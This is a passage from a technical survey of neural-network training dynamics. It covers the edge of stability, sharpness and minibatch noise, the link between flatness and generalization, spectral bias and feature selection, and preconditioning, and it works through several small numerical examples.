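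The textbook rule of setting the step size to 1 divided by the current sharpness also did badly. It lowers the loss at every step, but the steps shrink as sharpness rises. A step size fixed at 1 divided by the initial sharpness trained much faster, even though it often raised the loss.

It is still unclear why sharpness rises. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) argues that sharpness rises only when it would settle above its initial level and the effective step size is small enough to allow the increase.

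### How oscillation lowers sharpness

The reason training survives at the limit is better understood. *Self-Stabilization* derives it from the third-order term of the loss, which describes how curvature changes as the parameters move. Suppose that the parameters are a distance x from some reference point along the steepest eigenvector u, and write S for the sharpness. The gradient there is approximately

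∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

The first term is the gradient at the reference point. The second is the slope of the valley wall, which changes sign with x and so largely cancels as the parameters jump from side to side. The third depends on x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. Because gradient descent moves against the gradient, this third term pushes the parameters towards lower sharpness, and the push grows with the square of the oscillation's size.

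A valley with three parameters shows the whole cycle:

L = ½e^y x² − 0.1y − 0.1z

Here x is the position across the valley, whose curvature is e^y. Moving along y lowers the loss but makes the valley narrower, while moving along z lowers the loss without changing the valley's shape. With η = 0.02, the limit on the curvature is 100, and one step gives

new x = (1 − 0.02e^y)x
new y = y + 0.002 − 0.01e^y x²
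new z = z + 0.002

The table follows one cycle, starting when the curvature reaches 100 and x is 0.001.

| Step | Curvature across the valley | Size of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.001 |
| 45 | 109 | 0.05 |
| 55 | 99 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 90 | 0.04 |
| 119 | 100 | 0.0001 |

At first x is too small to matter, and the slope along y raises the curvature by about 0.2% per step. While the curvature is above 100, each jump across the valley is longer than the last. By step 45, the term in x² outweighs the slope along y, so the curvature starts to fall. It drops below 100 around step 55, and the jumps begin to shrink, but they are still large enough to push the curvature down to 90. Once they die away, the curvature climbs back to 100 and the next cycle begins.

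The loss is about 1.2 higher at step 55 than at the start. By step 119 it is 0.024 lower than at the start, because z has moved steadily throughout. Movement along y has not lowered the loss, because the oscillation undid it.

*Self-Stabilization* proves a general version of this under certain conditions. Gradient descent stays close to a path that minimizes the loss while keeping sharpness at or below 2/η. Along that path, each step omits only the component that would raise sharpness further. The analysis assumes progressive sharpening and allows only one eigenvalue to reach the limit, whereas several often do in real networks.

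### The averaged path

The individual jumps are hard to follow when several directions oscillate at once. In their later paper on central flows, Cohen and colleagues therefore describe only the average path, which the parameters trace out once the oscillations are smoothed away. With one unstable direction, the average position moves at each moment in the direction

−(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where σ² is the average of x². This is gradient flow with an added penalty on sharpness. To find σ², they use the observation that sharpness stays near 2/η. Only one value keeps it exactly there:

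σ² = −2(∇L·∇S)/|∇S|²

In the three-parameter valley, this gives σ² = 0.002. When the curvature reaches 100, the averaged path stops moving along y but continues along z. The oscillation adds ½ × 100 × 0.002 = 0.1 to the average loss, which matches its average contribution over the cycle in the table. Ordinary gradient flow would keep moving along y into increasingly narrow parts of the valley.

With several unstable directions, σ² becomes a covariance matrix. This matrix must keep every Hessian eigenvalue at or below 2/η and allow oscillation only in directions whose eigenvalue has reached 2/η. These conditions again determine the matrix uniquely.

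Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss along the averaged path never rises. The measured loss is therefore the sum of a steadily falling part and a part due to oscillation, similar to the river loss and hill loss in the river-valley theory. Here, however, the oscillation comes from instability and occurs even without gradient noise.

The central flow's predictions were accurate over thousands of steps. In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, sharpness reached the stability limit around step 3,000, and several eigenvalues had reached it by step 4,500. The central flow stayed close to the real parameters, while gradient flow moved steadily away from them. The predicted size of the oscillation along each direction also matched measurements. Similar calculations predicted the smoothed loss curves of a ResNet and a language-model-style transformer. However, the derivation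 is informal, covers only full-batch training, and takes the behaviour of sharpness from experiments instead of explaining it.

### Minibatches lower the ceiling

With minibatches, sharpness usually stays below 2/η, and the gap is larger when batches are smaller. One reason is that gradient noise also moves the parameters back and forth across the valley, which pushes them towards lower sharpness even when the step size is well within the stability limit.

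Add gradient noise of variance c along x to the three-parameter valley. In a steady state, the push from the fluctuations cancels the slope along y when

ηc/(2(2 − ηλ)) = 0.1

where λ is the curvature across the valley. With η = 0.02, a noise variance of 5 holds the curvature at 75, and a variance of 10 holds it at 50. Halving the batch size doubles the variance, so it takes the valley from the first state to the second. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* derives its sharpness correction from this kind of averaging.

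Minibatches also differ in curvature, which matters for stability. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, propose a measure that takes this into account. Write g for a minibatch's gradient and H for its own Hessian. Batch sharpness is

(average of g·Hg) / (average of |g|²)

On a quadratic, it equals 2/η exactly when an average step stops lowering the loss on the minibatch used for that step.

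In several image classifiers trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there for a range of step sizes and batch sizes, while full-batch sharpness levelled off at a lower value. The most convincing evidence is that raising the step size or shrinking the batch mid-run caused a spike in the loss, even though full-batch sharpness was below both the old limit and the new one. Full-batch sharpness therefore could not have been what limited the step size.

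Batch sharpness is not an exact stability limit, however. Suppose a model has one parameter, and half the minibatches have curvature 1 and half have curvature 3, all with their minimum at the same point. The mean squared error grows when η is above 0.8. The average curvature of 2 suggests a limit of 1, while the batch sharpness of 2.8 suggests 0.71. At η = 0.75, steps raise the loss on their own minibatches on average, yet the mean squared error shrinks by 19% per step. A theorem in the paper links batch sharpness clearly above 2/η to exponentially growing gradients, but it does not fit this example. The evidence that batch sharpness settles at 2/η therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

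The measured gaps can also be small. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports a run with 2/η = 200 and batches of 100 examples. The sharpness of the full loss was about 200, compared with 208 under full-batch descent. Batch sharpness was about 183, below both 2/η and the sharpness of the full loss, whereas Andreyev and Beneventano generally found batch sharpness to be higher than full-loss sharpness.

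It is also unclear which part of the minibatch noise makes sharpness settle well below 2/η under SGD. Andreyev and Beneventano did not see this effect when they added Gaussian noise to full-batch gradients. Only noise that kept the differences in curvature between batches produced it. The averaging argument does not depend on such differences, so the two explanations differ on how much ordinary gradient noise contributes.

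*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) points out that an oscillating loss does not show whether a run has reached the stability limit. SGD fluctuates in any valley, however flat. A better test is to raise the step size slightly. If noise is causing the fluctuations, they grow a little and settle again, whereas a run at the stability limit jumps to another region.

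### Language models

Cai and colleagues turned this test into a simulation for checkpoints of language models. At each checkpoint, they froze the quadratic approximation and added just enough curvature in every direction to cancel the most negative eigenvalue, so that negative curvature could not make the simulation diverge. After warmup, the added curvature was less than a tenth of the largest eigenvalue, so it should change the estimated limit only slightly. They then ran the optimizer on the corrected quadratic with step sizes above and below the one used in training. In one example, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the training step size but diverged at 1.2 times.

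They tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, using models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. Many of the models were at the edge of stability during the main part of training. After the early phase, though, simulations with small batches stayed bounded at every step size they tried. The edge tended to appear at a larger batch size for datasets with a larger critical batch size, but this comparison had only five data points.

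These small-batch results do not match those for the image classifiers, where batch sharpness reached 2/η at every batch size. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Cai and colleagues trained the language models with AdamW and adjusted the step size along with the batch size, whereas Andreyev and Beneventano used plain SGD and mostly varied one setting at a time.

Training can also continue with a step size far above the stability limit. At a peak step size of 0.04, the simulated limit was on average about a tenth of the real step size. The model still trained, but it ended with a higher loss than models trained at moderate step sizes.

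For AdamW, the relevant sharpness is the largest eigenvalue after the optimizer has rescaled the curvature. Kalra and colleagues derive its limit as

(2/η − γ)(1 + β)/(1 − β)

where β is the momentum coefficient and γ is the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. In GPT-style models, this sharpness fell during warmup, stayed near the limit while the step size was constant, and rose when the step size decayed. In public checkpoints of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, their substitute measure, critical sharpness, also rose as training went on.

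Zhou and colleagues describe the start of language-model training as the opposite of progressive sharpening, because the largest eigenvalue falls steeply after its initial jump. This fall is compatible with progressive sharpening because they measured the ordinary Hessian early in training, and Kalra and colleagues also note that sharpness usually drops before it rises.

### Does the limit select flat minima?

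Wu, Ma and E argued in 2018 that a large step size could determine which solution a network ends up with, because it rules out sharp regions. If a small disturbance moves gradient descent away from a minimum where the sharpness is above 2/η, the disturbance grows, so gradient descent cannot settle there.

For SGD the condition is stricter. Take one parameter, and suppose that every example has its minimum at the same point. Let h be the average curvature and s² its variance across examples. A step with B examples multiplies the mean squared error by (1 − ηh)² + η²s²/B, which is below 1 only if

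h + s²/(Bh) < 2/η

SGD cannot settle at minima that are too sharp, or at minima where the curvature of the loss varies too much between training examples. Smaller batches rule out more minima.

This argument rules out some minima but gives no reason to prefer any of the others. Wu, Ma and E also observed that full-batch gradient descent ended at minima whose sharpness was close to the stability limit of 2/η. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to progressive sharpening. In such runs, sharpness rises during training until the step size prevents it from rising much further.

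The network with two weights a and b, output ab and target 1 shows how instability can lead to a flatter minimum. Its sharpness at a minimum is a² + b². If the current error is r = ab − 1, one step changes the imbalance between the weights to

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²r²)(a² − b²)

In the limit of very small steps, the imbalance never changes. With larger steps, each update reduces the imbalance as long as the error is moderate and not zero. At η = 0.5, a minimum is stable only if its sharpness is below 4, so the minimum at a = 2, b = ½, with sharpness 4.25, is unstable. Weights that start near it oscillate, and they can settle only after the imbalance has fallen from 3.75 to 3.46 or less. In this example, the step size therefore leads gradient descent to a flatter minimum, where the network still outputs 1.

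Wang and Roberts (2025), in *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent*, study the same kind of product of weights. The leading eigenvector rotates as the weights become more equal, and they argue that such rotations help gradient descent find flatter regions. In a fully connected network trained with full-batch gradient descent on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, sharpness reached the stability limit at epoch 131. It fell abruptly around epoch 149 as the leading eigenvectors rotated strongly, and training was stable again by epoch 154. Suppressing updates along the unstable eigenvectors restored stability, which supports the claim that those directions drive the oscillation.

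They also report that larger step sizes improved performance on new data only once training became unstable, and that the benefit of large early steps lasted after the step size fell. This timing is evidence that instability helps, but it doesn't show that flatness caused the improvement, because large steps also affect which parameters the network reaches in other ways.

If the stability limit alone determined sharpness, reducing the step size should make a network sharper, and it often does. Sharpness rose after the reductions in Cohen and colleagues' full-batch runs and during decay in Kalra and colleagues' language models. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports the same for five language models with public checkpoints, though it uses a substitute for sharpness that measures how much random parameter changes alter a model's predictions.

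The ResNet-32 of Ghorbani and colleagues is an exception, because its large eigenvalues shrank after the step size was reduced. This may be due to the model's growing confidence under cross-entropy loss. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments with this loss, sharpness typically fell at the end of training even at a constant step size. Reducing the step size also removes fluctuations, which could let a classifier reach that stage sooner. Cai and colleagues found a less extreme exception, in which sharpness stayed well below the new stability limit for the rest of the run after a large enough drop in step size. A smaller step size allows sharpness to rise further, but whether it does depends on the loss and the data.

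### When noise leads to sharper solutions

Gradient noise does not always favour flat minima. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) solves a deep linear network with noisy labels, in which many parameter settings fit equally well. For small step sizes, SGD on average favours the settings where minibatch gradients fluctuate least, which are the flattest only if the label noise is equally strong in every output.

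A small case shows why. A network with two layers has to copy two independent inputs of variance 1 to two outputs. The second layer multiplies the two signals by p₁ and p₂, and the first layer multiplies them by 1/p₁ and 1/p₂, so the output is correct whatever the values of p₁ and p₂. The layers also contain weights that link each signal to the other output. These are zero at the solution but still contribute to the curvature. The sum of the Hessian eigenvalues, which Xu and colleagues use as their measure of sharpness, is

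2(p₁² + p₂² + 1/p₁² + 1/p₂²)

This is smallest, at 8, when p₁ = p₂ = 1. If the labels for the two outputs have noise variances τ₁² and τ₂², the size of the gradient fluctuations is proportional to

2(τ₁²p₁² + τ₂²p₂²) + (τ₁² + τ₂²)(1/p₁² + 1/p₂²)

The noise in each output is multiplied by that output's sensitivity to the weights. When one output is much noisier than the other, SGD can reduce the fluctuations by lowering the noisy output's sensitivity, even though this raises the quiet output's sensitivity. The fluctuations are smallest at p₁⁴ = (τ₁² + τ₂²)/(2τ₁²), with the corresponding formula for p₂.

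| Noise variances of the two labels | Sum of eigenvalues at SGD's preferred solution |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 8 |
| 1 and 100 | 19 |
| 1 and 10,000 | 146 |

All three solutions compute the same function. Full-batch gradient descent does not drift between them, because the average gradient is zero at each one. When Xu and colleagues switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch descent, the drift towards sharper parameters stopped.

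Uneven label noise also produced sharper solutions in fully connected networks, recurrent networks and transformers. Xu and colleagues suggest that this could contribute to sharpening in language models, since words such as "the" are much easier to predict than most nouns. The theory assumes small step sizes and stable training, so it does not cover the edge of stability, where large steps could suppress the sharper solutions.

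The data and the starting point can each determine whether SGD moves towards flatter or sharper parameters. If SGD settles at a certain sharpness, a run that starts below it will sharpen and one that starts above it will flatten, so a rise or fall in sharpness is not enough to establish a general bias towards sharper or flatter parameters.

### Conditioning and generalization

Even when training lowers sharpness, it may not speed up learning along flat directions. At the edge of stability, ηλ_max is 2, so to a first approximation each step removes a fraction 2λ/λ_max of the error along a flat direction with curvature λ. This fraction depends only on the ratio of the two curvatures, so lowering both by the same factor does not speed up learning.

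Other measures of flatness have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues model noisy training as a choice between basins, in which the optimizer favours those with a low value of

L* + ½τ log det H

Here L* is the loss at the bottom, det H is the product of the Hessian eigenvalues, and τ is a noise level proportional to η/B. A bowl with eigenvalues 100 and 1 has the same product as a bowl with eigenvalues 10 and 10, so the two count as equally flat, although the first has a condition number of 100 and the second has a condition number of 1. A bowl with eigenvalues 10 and 0.001 counts as flatter than either, and its condition number is 10,000.

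The link between flatness and performance on new data is also uncertain. Zhou and colleagues trained language models with 170 million parameters for 20,480 steps at different batch sizes. Smaller batches led to wider basins, but larger batches gave a lower validation loss. The fixed number of steps favoured larger batches, because the largest used 16 times as much text as the smallest. Smaller batches made faster progress per token. The result still shows that a wider basin does not guarantee a better model.

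Flatness may matter more for what happens to a model after pretraining. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* links the sharpness of a pretrained language model to how far its internal features drift during fine-tuning. The validation loss at the end of pretraining would not show such an effect.

A more basic objection is that sharpness depends on which parameters a network uses to compute its function. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, we can multiply all the weights and the bias going into a unit by 10 and divide the weights coming out of it by 10. Every prediction stays the same, but the sharpness can change greatly. In the two-weight network, rescaling the minimum at a = b = 1 this way raises the sharpness from 2 to 100.01. Xu and colleagues credit Dinh and colleagues with proving in 2017 that such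 rescaling can produce arbitrarily sharp solutions.

Wang and Roberts accept this objection but point out that sharpness is still a useful predictor of test performance in practice. This is possible because training does not produce arbitrary rescalings, and networks trained in similar ways may have comparable scales. Kalra and colleagues note that flatter solutions perform better on new data in some experiments and worse in others.

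## How conditioning affects which features are learned

Unequal curvature can influence which function a network computes, although sharpness is a poor guide to that function. Many solutions usually fit the training data, and gradient descent stops changing the parameters once the training error is gone. If the weights for one feature change much faster than the rest, the network can use that feature to remove most of the error before it has learned the others.

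### Two features that predict equally well

Suppose each input contains two numbers, x₁ = y and x₂ = 0.1y, where the label y is +1 or −1. Either number determines the label. A linear model predicts px₁ + qx₂, so any weights with p + 0.1q = 1 fit perfectly. With half the squared error as the loss, each step of gradient descent adds ηr to p and 0.1ηr to q, where r = 1 − p − 0.1q is the remaining error. So p moves ten times as far as q, and training from zero converges to p ≈ 0.990 and q ≈ 0.099.

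The larger feature, x₁, then supplies 99% of the prediction. If x₁ is missing from new data, the prediction shrinks to about 0.01y, and a little noise can reverse its sign. Longer training doesn't help because the training error is already zero, and every stable step size gives the same result. An optimizer that moved both weights equally would raise the smaller feature's share from 1% to 9%.

In this example, gradient descent favors p over q without training slowly. The curvature is 1 along p and 0.01 along q, and the two features' shares of the prediction are in the same ratio. But the Hessian's eigenvalues are 1.01 and 0, so the condition number, which ignores zero curvature, is 1, and gradient descent with the best step size reaches a solution in one step.

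Slow training matters when the larger feature is slightly unreliable. Suppose x₁ has the wrong sign in 5% of examples, so only x₂ can fit them all. The minimum is now at p = 0 and q = 10, and the condition number is about 535. After two steps with η = 1, p is 0.89 and q is 0.12, and the model classifies 95% of examples correctly. The smaller feature needs about 340 steps to outweigh the larger one and bring the accuracy to 100%. If training stops earlier, the model relies on the less reliable feature. A model with many spare parameters might memorize the exceptions before then, which would remove the error that makes q grow.

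### Wave patterns that convolutional networks miss

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found memorization of this kind in image networks. They tested generalization with the same artificial images they had used to measure convergence times, in which a single wave pattern of strength ε = 1 distinguishes the classes, but raised the noise level σ from 0.5 to 3. At that level, the 1,023 noise directions together contain about 9,200 times as much energy as the pattern.

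All the convolutional networks except LeNet, a small early design, fitted nearly all of their 10,000 training images. On new images, their accuracy depended heavily on the frequency and orientation of the wave. Even DenseNet, a very large network, generalized on only a few of the patterns, while logistic regression was almost perfect on all of them.

Logistic regression has only one weight per pixel, too few to memorize 10,000 arbitrary labels, so it has to use the wave. But size is not the whole explanation, since a fully connected network with about a million weights also generalized perfectly in a related test. Removing the pooling layers from the convolutional networks made their accuracy similar across wave patterns and improved it overall, even though this increased their capacity to memorize.

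Noise was necessary for most of the failures. Without it, every network but LeNet generalized for all the patterns.

### Finding preferred directions without training

Fourier patterns are only one possible set of directions, and training a network for every direction would take far too long. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore estimate an architecture's neural anisotropy directions from untrained networks. For each of many random initializations, they compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input, always at the same input. The estimated directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of these gradients, in order of decreasing eigenvalue.

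The eigenvalue is the mean squared slope of the output along the direction. If the eigenvalue is small, few random networks can respond strongly to changes in that direction, so solutions that depend on the direction should be harder to find. In practice, the method needs coarse gradients, which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues obtained by raising and lowering each pixel's value by 100 units.

Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, give an example with three pixels. A filter with weights θ₁ and θ₂ slides over the pixels, and pooling averages its two outputs:

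f = ½(θ₁x₁ + (θ₁ + θ₂)x₂ + θ₂x₃)

If the weights are independent and have equal variance, the gradient covariance is proportional to the matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1).

| Input direction | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 2, 1) | 3 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 0 |

In this model, the curvature that a signal of a given strength adds to the loss is proportional to the eigenvalue for its direction. A signal along (1, 2, 1) adds three times as much curvature as an equally strong signal along (−1, 0, 1), so the network learns it faster at a given step size. A signal along (1, −1, 1) adds none, because it cancels out of f whatever the weights are.

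When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues repeated the generalization experiment with the estimated directions instead of wave patterns, accuracy fell steadily from early directions to late ones. The order of the directions differed between architectures and did not simply run from low to high frequency. Accuracy depended most on direction in ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, although they perform best of the tested networks on ordinary photographs.

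### Two tests on photographs

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested whether these preferences matter for real images by adding an artificial clue to the CIFAR-10 training set. An image's content along any one direction is a single number, and they replaced this number with 0.05 or −0.05 in a few directions. They chose the signs and directions so that the clue alone identified each of the ten classes. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the altered images and tested it on unaltered ones.

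Test accuracy was very low when the clue was in the earliest directions. It rose gradually as they moved the clue to later directions, until the network generalized almost as if the clue were absent. They suggest that a network fits the data using the earliest directions it can, and that once the clue has removed the training error, the network ignores useful features in later directions.

This matches the selection argument, but the test images may exaggerate the effect because they still have their ordinary content in the directions that held the clue. According to a blog post by the researchers' group, LTS4, the early directions of most convolutional networks align mainly with low spatial frequencies, which also contain most of the content of natural images. A network that had learned to use the clue would therefore receive a large misleading value if the clue had been in an early direction,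 and a small one if it had been in a late direction. Setting the test images' values in those directions to zero would show how much this contributes to the effect.

For the second test, they wrote each training and test image as a combination of the neural anisotropy directions and reversed the order of the coordinates, so that content from the first direction moved to the last. The reversal is a rotation, so it loses no information and leaves the eigenvalues of the data covariance unchanged. Several convolutional networks still reached almost zero training error, but they did much worse on new images than networks trained on the originals.

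The original images clearly suit these architectures better, but slow learning in the late directions may not be the cause. Reversing the coordinates also scrambles the relation between neighbouring pixels, which convolution depends on. The LTS4 post says the group has no definite answer yet for tasks as complex as CIFAR-10.

### Slow learning or lost information?

Pooling can also harm generalization without affecting the speed of learning. It outputs fewer values than it receives, so different wave patterns can look the same afterwards (aliasing). If the noise contains a pattern that looks the same as the signal after pooling, it can obscure the signal.

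Pooling that averages neighbouring pairs of values merges each low frequency with a high one, and the squared factors by which it weakens the two add up to 1. For example, they might be 0.9 for the low frequency and 0.1 for the high one. At the noise level of the generalization experiment (ε = 1, σ = 3), the best possible classifier of the pooled values is then right 84% of the time if the signal is at the low frequency and the noise at the high one, but only 54% of the time if they are swapped. Better conditioning can't improve either figure. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues prove a general result of this kind and treat this merging, called aliasing, as a separate mechanism from the curvature in their lemma.

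A trainable filter placed before the pooling layer could remove the competing noise, which is why the linear model loses no information. The small filters in a real network can only partly separate frequencies, so both mechanisms may contribute.

The experiments do not fully separate the effects of aliasing and unequal curvature. Removing pooling eliminates aliasing, but it also makes signals pass through the network with more equal strength, which evens out the curvature. The neural anisotropy directions don't distinguish the two effects either, because they come from gradients with respect to the input, whereas the Hessian describes changes in the parameters. In the three-pixel example, learning is slower along (−1, 0, 1) and impossible along (1, −1, 1), yet both appear as late directions.

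The best evidence against lost information as the full explanation is that ResNet-18 eventually generalized perfectly for all the directions tested when it had enough training images, still with σ = 3. More examples can't restore information that the network always discards. They do make memorization harder, which would force the network to use the signal. (If the number of epochs stayed fixed, as in the main experiments, more examples also meant more training steps and so more time to learn slow features.)

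The experiments therefore establish that these architectures are biased toward some input directions and that this bias affects which features they use, but not that curvature causes the bias. A stronger test would change the loss curvature for a single architecture while leaving the functions it can represent unchanged.

### Spectral bias

The link between curvature and learned functions is clearer for spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. Two groups observed this bias independently, and researchers later explained it with the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018).

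For two inputs, the kernel is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the parameters. It is large if a parameter change that raises one prediction also tends to raise the other. Computing it for every pair of n training examples gives an n × n matrix. When the loss is half the mean squared error, the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian is built from the same gradients, so its nonzero eigenvalues are those of the kernel matrix divided by n. Each eigenvector of the kernel matrix is a pattern of predictions across the examples. As long as the kernel stays constant, the component of the error along that pattern is multiplied by the usual factor of 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the pattern's kernel eigenvalue divided by n.

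Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed that the kernel stays constant in the limit of infinite width. Stopping training early then favours the patterns with large eigenvalues. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for two-layer networks of finite width trained by gradient descent. If the network is wide enough and there are enough training examples, the error in the patterns with eigenvalues of at least λ is multiplied by about 1 − λ at each step, until a small remainder is left.

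They also bounded the eigenvalues for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, where the patterns are polynomials of increasing degree. On a sphere of dimension 100, the lower bounds for degrees 1, 2 and 3 are proportional to 1, 0.01 and 0.0001. If the true eigenvalues fall equally fast, each degree takes a hundred times as many steps to learn as the one before.

The strength of the bias also depends on the activation function. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) explains that the eigenvalues fall as a power of the frequency for ReLU but exponentially for infinitely smooth activation functions. It also suggests that small step sizes and plain SGD strengthen the bias. *Spectral methods* (2026) states that the kernel explanation is valid only in certain situations.

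In spectral bias, frequency describes how rapidly a network's output varies with its input, whereas in the wave-pattern experiments it describes how rapidly pixel values vary across an image. A classifier that detects fine stripes relies on a high-frequency image, but its output can still be a linear function of the pixels, which is a polynomial of degree 1. This is true of all the wave-pattern tasks, so a fully connected network, which treats all input directions alike, should learn them equally easily, as it did in the experiments. The tasks can differ in difficulty only if the architecture treats some input directions differently.

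The kernel can describe that case too. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* replaces a network with its linear approximation at initialization. For a linear target along an input direction u and Gaussian inputs, the match between target and kernel is

|Mu|²

where M is the average derivative of the output with respect to both the parameters and the input. This match, called alignment, equals the kernel eigenvalue if the target is an eigenfunction (the counterpart of an eigenvector for all possible inputs). Ranking directions by |Mu|² gives a version of the neural anisotropy directions that has a direct connection to learning speed, at least for the linear approximation.

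*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* also tests the kernel's predictions on real networks by relabeling CIFAR-10 images with the signs of different eigenfunctions. When the eigenvalue was smaller, ResNet-18 took more iterations to reach a training loss of 0.01, and its parameters moved further. Validation accuracy also fell for both the networks and their linear approximations. The approximations predicted which labels were harder to learn much better than they predicted the networks' accuracy. They did considerably better than the networks on the eigenfunction labels, but worse on linear targets along the neural anisotropy directions. One reason for the differences is that a real network's kernel changes during training.

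### The geometric invariance hypothesis

Movahedi and colleagues extend the work on preferred directions to nonlinear tasks. In one task, the two classes form concentric circles in a plane inside a high-dimensional input space, and the other dimensions contain noise. A fully connected network can learn the task for any plane. ResNet-18 seldom generalizes when the plane is random, but it does when both of the plane's axes match the network's preferred directions.

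Their explanation uses the input-gradient covariance, averaged over inputs, which they write as G. Let S be the covariance of the training inputs. For a wide linear convolutional network with one hidden layer and global average pooling, they prove that the change in G at the start of training is approximately proportional to

GSG

Suppose the inputs vary equally in two directions, and G has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 in those directions. The initial change is 10,000 times larger in the first direction than in the second. For a wide fully connected network with one hidden layer and high-dimensional inputs, G is proportional to the identity, so the change depends only on S.

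The geometric invariance hypothesis is that, in networks generally, G, a matrix over input directions, hardly changes in directions where it starts out small, even later in training. The theory treats training as gradient flow, so it does not depend on steep directions limiting the step size. Movahedi and colleagues attribute the near-invariance to a large condition number, but they mean the condition number of G, not of the Hessian.

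The experiments tested the hypothesis on LeNet, ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. In the experiment closest to the two-feature regression, the training images contained two features that each identified the class, a linear one along a single direction and a nonlinear one in the form of rings. The rings always lay in directions that the network preferred. When the linear feature did too, the networks used it and ignored the rings. As the linear feature was moved to less preferred directions, the networks relied increasingly on the rings. If the networks had a general preference for simple features, they would have used the linear one every time.

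In another experiment, Movahedi and colleagues labelled photographs with linear, quadratic or sinusoidal rules along different directions. All the models fitted the training data completely, but their accuracy on new images was lower for directions with smaller eigenvalues of GSG. The transformer followed the same trend as the convolutional networks, so the effect does not require convolution as the main operation. They make no claims about large datasets or foundation models, and they left out the transformer's normalization layers in the tests on photographs.

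One result points to slow learning. ResNet-18 had difficulty fitting random labels when the inputs varied most in the network's least preferred directions. The difficulty faded with larger training sets, but returned when the batches were also enlarged to keep the number of steps constant, so the extra training steps had helped, not the extra data. However, this result concerns the fit to the training data, and a preference in generalization can remain after the fit is perfect, as in the two-feature regression.

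ResNet-18 still learned features in the preferred directions more easily at every step size tested (0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1). It always reached 100% training accuracy, but larger steps generally gave better accuracy on new data, and the smallest step hurt it.

### How oscillation can strengthen weak features

In the linear regression, the two weights move in the same proportion at any step size. In a network, large steps can change the balance. Consider a single filter with output f = s² + q², where s is its response to a strong pattern of length 1 and q its response to a weak pattern of length 0.2. One training example contains both patterns, and its target is 1. With half the squared error, a step gives

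new s = (1 + 2η(1 − f)) s
new q = (1 + 0.08η(1 − f)) q

If both responses start at 0.01 and η = 0.1, s grows to about 1 and removes the error while q grows by only about 20%.

A solution that uses only the strong pattern is stable for η below 0.5. With η = 0.55, the output soon alternates between about 0.66 and 1.25. Each cycle raises s by 37% and then lowers it by 27%, back to where it was. The shortfall in the output that causes the rise has to be larger than the excess that causes the fall, so the output is too low on average, and q grows by about 0.4% per cycle.

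Shifting some of the output to the weak pattern lowers the sharpness. The oscillation can die out only once the weak pattern supplies about 9.5% of the output, so large steps lead to a flatter solution that uses both patterns.

*Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that step size can determine whether a two-layer convolutional network trained with SGD learns a weak feature. In the paper's data, every example contains a weak feature, and most also contain a strong one at least ten times as large. With small steps, the network fits the data but its response to the weak feature stays near its initial size, so its accuracy is near chance when the strong feature is missing. With large steps that keep the outputs oscillating, it learns the weak feature well enough to classify those examples too.

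The proof assumes, without deriving it, that the oscillation persists. For the single filter, the theorem's range of step sizes corresponds to η between 0.25 and 0.4, where any oscillation dies out, so it is unclear how often all the theorem's conditions hold together. In Lu and colleagues' simulation, the large step size corresponds to η = 0.6, which is above the theorem's range but produces lasting oscillation.

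That simulation used 16 training examples and 32 test examples, four of which lacked the strong feature. Averaged over five runs, test accuracy was 99.38% with large steps and 93.75% with small ones. The lower figure is what a network would score by guessing on those four examples and getting the rest right.

Lu and colleagues also report that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did better on new images with a step size of 0.75 than with 0.01. They did not identify weak features in the photographs, so other effects of large steps could explain the improvement.

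## Changing the curvature that the optimizer meets

Preconditioning changes the curvature that the optimizer meets, which choosing a better step size or adding momentum does not. It multiplies the gradient by a matrix P before each step. A good P shortens the steps along directions of high curvature and lengthens them along directions of low curvature, but it is hard to find for a network with billions of parameters.

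### Gradient descent in new coordinates

A preconditioned step is

new w = w − ηP∇L(w)

Suppose that P is symmetric and has only positive eigenvalues, and write w = P^(1/2)v. The gradient with respect to v is then P^(1/2)∇L, so plain gradient descent on v gives

new v = v − ηP^(1/2)∇L(w)

Multiplying both sides by P^(1/2) turns this back into the preconditioned step. Preconditioning is therefore ordinary gradient descent in different coordinates, where the Hessian is

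P^(1/2) H P^(1/2)

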